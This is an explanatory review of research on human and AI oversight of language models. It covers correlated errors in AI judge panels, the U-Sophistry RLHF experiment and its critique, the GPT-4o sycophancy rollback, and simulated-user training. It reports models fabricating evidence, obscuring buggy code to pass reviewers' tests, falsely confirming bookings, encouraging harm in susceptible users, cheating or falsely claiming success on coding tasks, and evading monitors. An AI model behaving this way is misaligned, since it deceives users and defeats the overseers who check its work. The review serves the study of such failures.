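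People caught the model's errors less often than even the 37.5% success rate suggests. When Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations, they found that in 20 of them the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer. Another 12 successes came from slips, outside help, prior knowledge or luck. In the remaining 40, or 21% of all 192 cases, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. Those successes relied on the model contradicting itself or revealing useful information, which a more consistent model might not do.

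People who read arguments for both sides scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant benefit from the arguments in their planned tests of overall accuracy. Those who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, where oversight matters most. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated.

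#### Study 2: researching the answer

The participants in Study 1 spent only about seven minutes per question and had no outside sources. The second experiment removed both limits. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they first stated how likely they thought each option was, then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then stated their confidence again, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final estimate. Half also received six suggestions from the same model on what to investigate.

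The suggestions didn't help participants, who scored 73% with them and 74% without. Subject experts thought only 39% of the suggestions on questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The research still helped somewhat, since confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right and the average probability on the correct answer increased.

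The total scores don't show how often people caught GPT-4's mistakes. Someone who always agreed with it would score 75%, and so would someone who rejected five of the 12 wrong answers and five of the 36 right ones. Recchia and colleagues also compared the two groups on just the questions GPT-4 got wrong, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

They attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, though the experiment can't fully separate that bias from the effect of misleading evidence. GPT-4 may have erred on the questions where the obvious sources are wrong, and those sources would mislead an unbiased researcher too. A cleaner test would compare people who had seen GPT-4's wrong answer with people researching the same questions without it. The ten people who worked without AI could have begun such a comparison, but the group was very small.

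That group's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, against 4 among participants who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two members scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, and two scored 50% and 58%. Participants who all start from the same answer are likely to get similar scores and to share that answer's mistakes. Similar scores don't prove that they share mistakes, because people can have equal scores and err on different questions. But the narrower spread is a reason to doubt that several reviewers of the same output give independent opinions.

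### How much several reviewers add

Statisticians measure this problem with the effective number of reviewers. Count each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ρ (rho) be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors across many items. With *K* reviewers, each with error variance σ², the average of their errors has the variance

σ² × (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / *K*.

Independent reviewers would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reviewers:

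*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ).

If nine reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the nine are equivalent to 9 / 5 = 1.8 independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers at the same correlation could never raise that number above 2, because it approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The same arithmetic applies to several research findings that share a flaw, a problem that also arises when AI agents do research.

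The effective number of reviewers describes the precision of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Suppose every reviewer gets the same 10% of items wrong because of a shared blind spot, and makes independent mistakes on 10% of the rest. Each reviewer is then wrong 19% of the time, a majority of three 12.5% of the time, and a majority of nine 10.1% of the time. The correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.47, which makes the nine equivalent to 1.9 independent reviewers. Yet their majority vote eliminates nearly all the random mistakes, and the errors that remain come almost entirely from the blind spot, which voting can't correct.

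In this example, when all nine reviewers agree, they are wrong 22% of the time, which is more often than a single reviewer. They always agree inside the blind spot, but on more than half of the other items at least one of them makes a random mistake, so the verdict isn't unanimous.

### Panels of AI judges

Several groups measured these correlations in 2026, using AI models as the reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and used the majority label of 100 human annotators as the answer key. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel that checked labels for online shopping.

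| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

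Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

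Using models from different companies helped less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Question difficulty alone didn't explain this, at least when measured by how well the small models did. In the *SynthAVE* panel, however, the correlation was higher between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different ones (0.34).

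Asking one model several times adds even less. Yang and colleagues found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 among repeated verdicts, and the accuracy of their smallest judge rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that majority voting added just 0.06% among small judges that were already nearly 89% accurate.

A panel can still be more accurate than any of its members when their errors are correlated, as the one in *SynthAVE* was. But a more independent panel isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added small models to the three leading ones, the panel became far more independent. On one benchmark, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the leading models alone. On a second, harder benchmark, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

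### Panels of people

None of these correlations can substitute for correlations between human reviewers. Kohli makes a rough comparison by drawing ten human labels per item from the annotators' responses, which gives an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. This would make people about twice as independent as the models. But the majority of those same annotators also determined the correct answer, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. The comparison therefore captures disagreement between individuals but can't reveal a blind spot that most people have. Carro and colleagues worked with panels of human judges (discussed again with the debate experiments).

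Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing judges on a small set of trusted examples to find the errors they share. The examples have to cover the relevant errors. The average correlation can still mislead, because it can fall while the majority becomes less reliable if the errors are concentrated in one group of judges.

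## Has training on human approval been shown to make errors harder to spot?

In a 2024 study, presented the following year at the machine learning conference ICLR, Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on reviewers' approval makes the errors they miss more common. They had people review the model's outputs from before and after training, and checked those reviews against an answer key. Reviewers accepted many more wrong outputs from the trained model, although it was hardly more accurate than the original. Critics who later examined the code think flaws in the experiment's set-up caused much of this effect.

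### The tasks, the rewards and the reviewers

Wen and colleagues call the effect U-Sophistry, where the U stands for "unintended". A model gets better at convincing people it is right when it is wrong, although its developers never aimed for this. Earlier researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by training it to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would also make models misleading.

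One task was the QuALITY reading test, with the four answer options cut to two, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had chosen most often. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. The other task was APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems, for which the model wrote Python programs.

The training followed the usual order:

1. A model with 7 billion parameters learned each task by imitation, from 531 answers with arguments for QuALITY and 2,148 programs for APPS. These are the starting models.
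2. For QuALITY, the researchers built two alternative reward models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 examples of human verdicts on answers and the arguments for them. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two models' replies to their own prompts. For APPS, which had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, the two easiest tests served as the reward.
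3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the starting models to earn more of these rewards.

There were three set-ups, two for QuALITY and one for APPS. People then reviewed outputs the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which were which.

The QuALITY reviewers were 35 freelancers, all native English speakers, and the APPS reviewers were 10 students with experience in Python. Wen and colleagues first hired 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for APPS, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, such as $3 rather than $1.50 on QuALITY. They rated their confidence that an output was correct in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted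 as approval.

### What changed after training

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little change | −1.8 points | little change |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

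The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This rules out the explanation that the trained model failed on questions that are harder to check. But two wrong programs for the same problem can have different bugs, so the comparison doesn't hold the errors themselves constant. The trained model might have made fewer obvious mistakes, disguised its mistakes better, or both.

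Since correctness barely moved, these results are evidence that errors became harder to see rather than more common. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many more errors got past the reviewers. As in Lang and colleagues' proof, approval minus correctness equals the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. The reviewers' error rate is the sum of these two shares. With the general reward on QuALITY, the share of wrong but accepted answers therefore rose by 9.3 percentage points, while the share of right but rejected ones fell by only 1.9. If reviewers had only become more lenient, they would also have rejected noticeably fewer right answers. On APPS, if correctness stayed exactly the same, wrong programs account for almost all of the rise in approval.

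After training with the task-specific reward, reviewers accepted wrong QuALITY answers more often than right ones. About half of the answers were right both before and after training, so the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones is roughly one minus twice the reviewers' error rate. This difference fell from about 18 points to 4 with the general reward, and from about 14 points to −17 with the task-specific reward. A negative difference is the situation in Case B of the constructed example, where further optimisation makes a model less accurate.

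Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of reviewers in the two QuALITY set-ups and for 90% on APPS, so a few gullible reviewers are unlikely to have distorted the averages. Chance is an unlikely cause of the QuALITY results (p = 0.003 for each reward), but the APPS result, which comes from only ten reviewers, is just under the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.049). Reviewers also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

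The most useful check was a control that rewarded true correctness, using the answer key for QuALITY and all of the tests for APPS. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. On QuALITY, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing, since the reward didn't depend on them, and reviewers often answered that they were unsure. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which depended on what the reward measured.

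### How the errors got past reviewers

Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence. The starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer, and reviewers found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up figures, and one reviewer agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong option, which can mislead even a reviewer who looks them up. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the starting model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and reviewers noticed.

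On APPS, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a reviewer's tests, usually three to five, although the model had never seen those tests in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for the problem and the starting model's program passed 58.3%, but only the starting model's program failed any of the reviewer's tests.

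The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Reviewers struggled to follow them, so they relied on running tests, on which these programs did well. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

As those familiar mistakes disappear, the remaining errors are concentrated in reviewers' blind spots, as the algebra predicts. The complicated code also makes any remaining mistake harder to find, including ones that reviewers would have noticed in a tidier program. Wen and colleagues measured the drop in readability across programs, but their evidence for the other tactics is mainly selected cases and reviewers' comments, which don't establish how much each tactic contributed.

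They also tried to detect the wrong programs without human help, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Other researchers had used one on a model deliberately trained to write vulnerable code when it saw a trigger, and it separated bad programs from good ones with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing. On the model trained for approval, a similar probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a model with a planted trigger has two distinct modes of behaviour, which leave different traces in its activations. A model that writes a bad program while attempting a good one may have no such difference for a probe to detect.

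### The missing stories

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect was an artefact. They reran the QuALITY set-up with the general reward, using the original code, and got much the same outcome as before, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B 88.5% of the time.

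The model answered B whatever the question, so it was hardly using the passage. The reason may be that the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, compare the full and shortened passages. It judged that the shortened passage lacked enough information to settle the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

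This left the model almost no room to improve. If it answered every question that could be answered from the shortened text and guessed between two options on the rest, it would score about 56%. Chandna and colleagues read the original charts as showing accuracy of about 52% before training and 50% after. Hardly any method could have made the QuALITY model much more accurate on that text, so the finding that training didn't improve its accuracy is very weak evidence about RLHF.

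The reward model received even less information. It was given the question, the two options and the trained model's answer with its argument, but no part of the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. This is an extreme case of the partial observability that Lang and colleagues analysed. Wen and colleagues don't discuss the omission. A table in their appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the trained model's inputs, so a reader could easily take this for shorthand.

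Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, since the older model couldn't take in texts of that length. They also had the model reason before it chose an answer instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions so that it could see which of the quotations in an argument really came from the story. With these changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. (Their appendix gives 36% and 70%, and mentions that some answers early in training ran out of space before the model had chosen an option.)

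The flaws on APPS were milder. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have rewarded dense code, which would help explain why the trained model's programs were so hard to read. They didn't rerun this part of the experiment, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect there.

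### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. Reviewers with limited time can't check every answer against a long text, so a reward model without access to the text imitates them. The first author also pointed to earlier experiments with QuALITY in which human judges couldn't see the full story. They defended the shortened passages by saying that popular training software commonly truncates texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones, even if the leading laboratories can. Wen and colleagues maintain that the deception was unintended, because they neither told the model to mislead anyone nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

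Chandna and colleagues answered the point about earlier judges in their critique. Those judges couldn't read the story, but they had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The reward model had no such tool, so the trained model wasn't penalized for inventing quotations. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper describes its method as a standard training pipeline without mentioning these limits. Both groups seem to have a point. Nobody set out to produce a misleading model, but a developer who found that the reward model had never seen the text would normally treat this as a bug and fix it.

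### How much of the result survives

The critique undermines the QuALITY results as a measure of what ordinary training does, but it is less clear that missing text alone caused the behaviour. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. In a follow-up run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but again withheld the full story from both the model and the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking they had seen with the original code didn't return. This suggests that the choice of model or the prompts also mattered, and they didn't test the two separately.

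They reply that this would only make the original result more fragile. If using a newer model removed the effect, it may not generalise across models, and if changing the prompts removed it, it may not hold in slightly more realistic settings. That is a fair reason not to rely on the size of the effect, but it is separate from the argument about missing text.

The critics also define reward hacking narrowly, as reward going up while accuracy goes down. In the original experiment accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, and the worry was that approval rose without any gain in accuracy. In the follow-up run accuracy was again flat. If the reward rose in that run too, as the critics' description of their charts implies, the model was learning to score better without being right more often. This doesn't count as hacking by the critics' definition, but it is close to what Wen and colleagues were worried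 about.

The successful repair is also hard to interpret because it gave the reward model the whole story and a way to recognise false quotations. It shows that training can improve accuracy when the judge has the means to check, which few people doubted. The dispute is about what happens when the judge lacks them. Wen and colleagues' version of that case was probably too restrictive, though. A person with three minutes can't read a story that takes at least fifteen, but can search it for a quotation or read the paragraph that seems most relevant. The reward model could do neither. A reward model that saw part of the story, while the model in training saw all of it, would have imitated a hurried reviewer better, but neither group tested this combination.

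The argument now depends more on the APPS experiment. Its code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, and the control run, which used all the tests as the reward, showed that the model could become more accurate. The reward was also reasonably close to how the reviewers judged. But this set-up had ten reviewers and the weakest statistics, and its reward was a hand-written rule, so it can't show what a reward model trained on people's ratings would have done. Zhang's experiment, where weak tests did almost no harm, is a further reason for caution, although it had no human reviewers.

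Some of the tricks the models learned in training also worked on people, and this part of the original finding doesn't depend on how realistic the training was. The models learned to satisfy a reward model or two simple tests, and never encountered the people who later reviewed their work. Those people could read the passage or run the program, so the tricks might easily have failed on them, as often happens when models are optimised against crude measures. This seems to be the study's most secure result, even if it holds only for small models on two tasks.

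#### No human test of the repaired model

Chandna and colleagues had no human reviewers, so they measured whether the repaired model was right more often, but not whether its remaining errors were harder to spot. Both could be true. In their repaired run, the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. With the same reward in the original study, reviewers accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. At those rates, reviewers of the repaired run would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per hundred answers before training and about 20 after, even though each remaining error would have been much more likely to go unnoticed. The number would have risen only if reviewers had accepted more than 85% of the remaining wrong answers.

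If the repaired run is typical of ordinary training, training seems unlikely to increase the number of uncaught errors on this task, but the errors that remain may or may not be harder to see. Finding out would require repeating the human part of the experiment with the repaired model. A brief search in October 2026 found no study that has done this, and no other replication with human reviewers. Chandna and colleagues say they ran so few experiments because their computing resources were limited, and each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. They don't doubt the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their users.

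## What do systems in actual use show?

Wen and colleagues paid their reviewers to look for mistakes. Chatbot users, by contrast, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down while doing something else, often before they can know how the advice will turn out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that developers are interested in these ratings because they are free and keep coming in.

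Users also reveal more about themselves. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so training can only reinforce tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages contain clues to who is doing the rating, which means that training can also reinforce tricks that work on one kind of person. (Annotators who chat with the model themselves give away some of the same clues.)

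### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

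ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made things worse because they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no comparison with only the ratings removed, so we don't know how much they contributed. In its first statement, quoted in a forum thread titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

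Before the update launched, OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations used to decide launches measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on the same kind of people making the same kind of judgement.

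People were able to notice the fault. Some testers had sensed it before the launch, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes a public controversy within days. One flattering reply can pass for ordinary politeness, so the problem may have been easier to see once people compared many conversations. As in Case B of the constructed example, users approved of worse replies, judged by OpenAI's own written policy against sycophancy. But the resulting errors were visible enough for the company to withdraw the update in under a week. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

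### Training on susceptible users

OpenAI mixed user ratings with other signals. To see what happens when a model learns from user ratings alone, Williams and colleagues replaced the users with language models, since trying this on the public would have been unethical in the situations they studied. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a training algorithm designed for such ratings made the approved behaviour more likely. The conversations were of four kinds:

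- A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes to be encouraged.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see this.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks about politics and likes to hear agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In the booking conversations, the model falsely told users that their booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of travelling so that the failed booking wouldn't matter. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

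Every simulated user in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy runs with a mixture of users. Some had descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the rest seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions no longer said that these users were gullible.

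A small minority of users can be enough to reinforce a reply because the reweighting formula given earlier applies to each prompt separately. Disapproval from everyone else doesn't make the model less likely to give susceptible users a reply they like, as long as it can tell the groups apart.

This kind of behaviour is hard to detect from averages. If a model harms every susceptible user and nobody else, and those users account for 2% of conversations, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing no harmful ones. A standard benchmark may be even less likely to detect the behaviour, because its prompts may lack the cues that trigger it. On published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

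Anyone who read the harmful therapy conversations would have seen the problem immediately, and an AI judge (GPT-4o-mini) could recognise it too. Only the user's approval and the averaging hid it. A false booking confirmation is better hidden, because the user finds out only when there is no ticket.

The researchers then had the AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model stopped inventing successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge often failed to recognise as harmful. This is a fairly direct example of a check removing the errors it detects while training produces others it misses. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's benchmark scores.

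Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the simulated users to reward it. They concede that the set-up for first-time harmful behaviour was unrealistic. Their results are good evidence that training can find a weakness in a small group of raters, but they don't show how many real users have such weaknesses.

### Rating advice after the outcome

A traveller who rated the chatbot after arriving at the airport without a ticket would presumably rate it lower. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training an assistant on such later ratings improves its advice. The main setting was an online shop where the assistant could see a table of each product's features but the customer could not. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none.

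A larger language model played the customers during training. One version of the assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF. The other learned from ratings given after the simulated customer found out how the purchase turned out. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The one trained with hindsight told the customer that none met the requirement.

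Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, who each used one of the two versions in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
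|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. On average, people who used the version trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. Yet before they knew the outcome, they were as satisfied as the others, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with their true utility.

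The human study didn't include the model from before training, so it can't show that training on immediate ratings made the advice worse. The evidence for that comes from simulations, in which satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell.

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. If the customer sees a simulated outcome before rating, exaggerating no longer raises the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, provided its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said. Showing the simulated outcome removes the incentive to mislead customers about the outcome, but it doesn't correct a systematic error in the simulation. If the simulation always left out a defect in one brand, training would still reward the assistant for recommending that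 brand.

Hindsight also works best when outcomes become clear quickly. A buyer soon learns whether a television has the right resolution, but the effects of financial or medical advice may take years to appear and are hard to trace back to one conversation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations will need more elaborate simulations.

### False claims of success

Coding agents report on their own work, and users who can't check the code must rely on those reports. Developers can test an agent's honesty by giving it an impossible task, because any claim of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues, citing the developers' documents, report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show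 which model is more honest.

A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces Anthropic's results for several models and gives the same 45%. An instruction against cheating in the prompt lowered the rate for Opus 4.7 to 12.5%. The same instruction lowered the rate for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, only from 45% to 37.5%. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per condition. If so, a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The large drop for Opus 4.7 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences between models could be.

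Anthropic has since reported improvement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes the model as much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. It also found that the model sometimes reasoned about how its output would be graded, though this seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, that model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent models. It more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless.

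These results count against the idea that false claims must keep accumulating as developers train more capable models. Bowkis and colleagues also think many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. A person who reads the code or runs a proper test can often see that the work is incomplete, even if the automated check accepted it. However, the figures don't establish the cause. A model may have learned to cheat because an automated test rewarded it, without fooling any human reviewer.

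On an impossible task, every claim of success is false, so a model can't improve its score by making the claim more convincing. On ordinary tasks, developers can count only the false claims they recognise, so a lower count could mean that the model is more honest, that its false claims are harder to spot, or both. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

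### The errors nobody found

We know about all of these cases because somebody noticed them, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 visible errors and 100 hidden ones, and that investigators find 90% of the visible errors and 5% of the hidden ones, or 95 in total. If training then removes 80 of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, investigators searching at the same rates will find only 23. The number of errors found falls by 76%, but the actual number falls by only 40%. Most of the errors found after training are still visible ones, even though 83% of the remaining errors are hidden.

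Monitoring of systems in actual use has the same limitation. Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety restrictions or switching off permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That is reassuring about behaviour the monitoring can recognise, but the figure puts no upper limit on how often the model misbehaves in ways the monitoring can't recognise.

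Selection bias can also make the problem look more common than it is. Dramatic failures get more attention than harmless ones, and researchers design experiments where they expect models to fail. So the known cases show that these failures can happen, but are a poor guide to how common they are.

A statistical method that ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many errors a search has missed. Two teams search the same outputs independently. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 50, and 25 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 25 = 80. Together the teams have found 65, so about 15 remain. But the method assumes that every error has some chance of being found and that the teams' chances of finding it are independent. Errors in a blind spot that both teams share have no chance of being found, so another 100 of them would leave the estimate at 80.

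#### Planting a fault and looking for it

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting a fault themselves and asking others to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a team at Anthropic did this. The team first trained a model on invented documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these mistakes and not to admit doing so.

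The model also exploited the other five, and even new ones it had only read about in a prompt. In the experiments described earlier, models found a judge's errors partly by luck. A model that tries to please its rater in general, and has read about the rater's weaknesses, depends less on luck. Marks and colleagues taught their model the weaknesses and the habit of exploiting them, so the experiment can't show how likely this behavior is to arise in ordinary training.

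Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to the model and its training data all worked out what it was doing, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to trick the model into revealing what it was doing, and using a tool that identifies patterns in its internal activity.

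This is encouraging evidence that outsiders can sometimes discover such behaviour even in a model that has learned to conceal it. But the experiment involved only one model and four teams of differing size and experience, so it gives no reliable detection rate. Marks and colleagues also warn that the search may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the training data, because some documents explicitly described the reward model's supposed mistakes. If a real reward model has a bias nobody has noticed, auditors may have no such document to find.

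## Can debate protect a judge who is wrong in predictable ways?

Auditors look for hidden errors in a finished model, while debate aims to expose them during training by rewarding a second AI system for pointing them out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for questions too hard for a person to judge alone. A capable opponent can show the judge an error the judge would otherwise have missed. It is less clear how the opponent can help when the judge sees the error and still misjudges it.

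### The rules of the game

In the basic version of debate, two AI systems receive the same question. Each states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

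Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska without knowing about the express service, so the debate continues until neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

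The debaters never discuss the beaches or the weather. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, so the debate follows a single line of argument and can stay short. If Bob was free to attack any part of Alice's case and his best attack failed, the judge has some reason to trust the parts he didn't attack.

This reasoning rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings but not others. Where it is true, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. The rules allow both to give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

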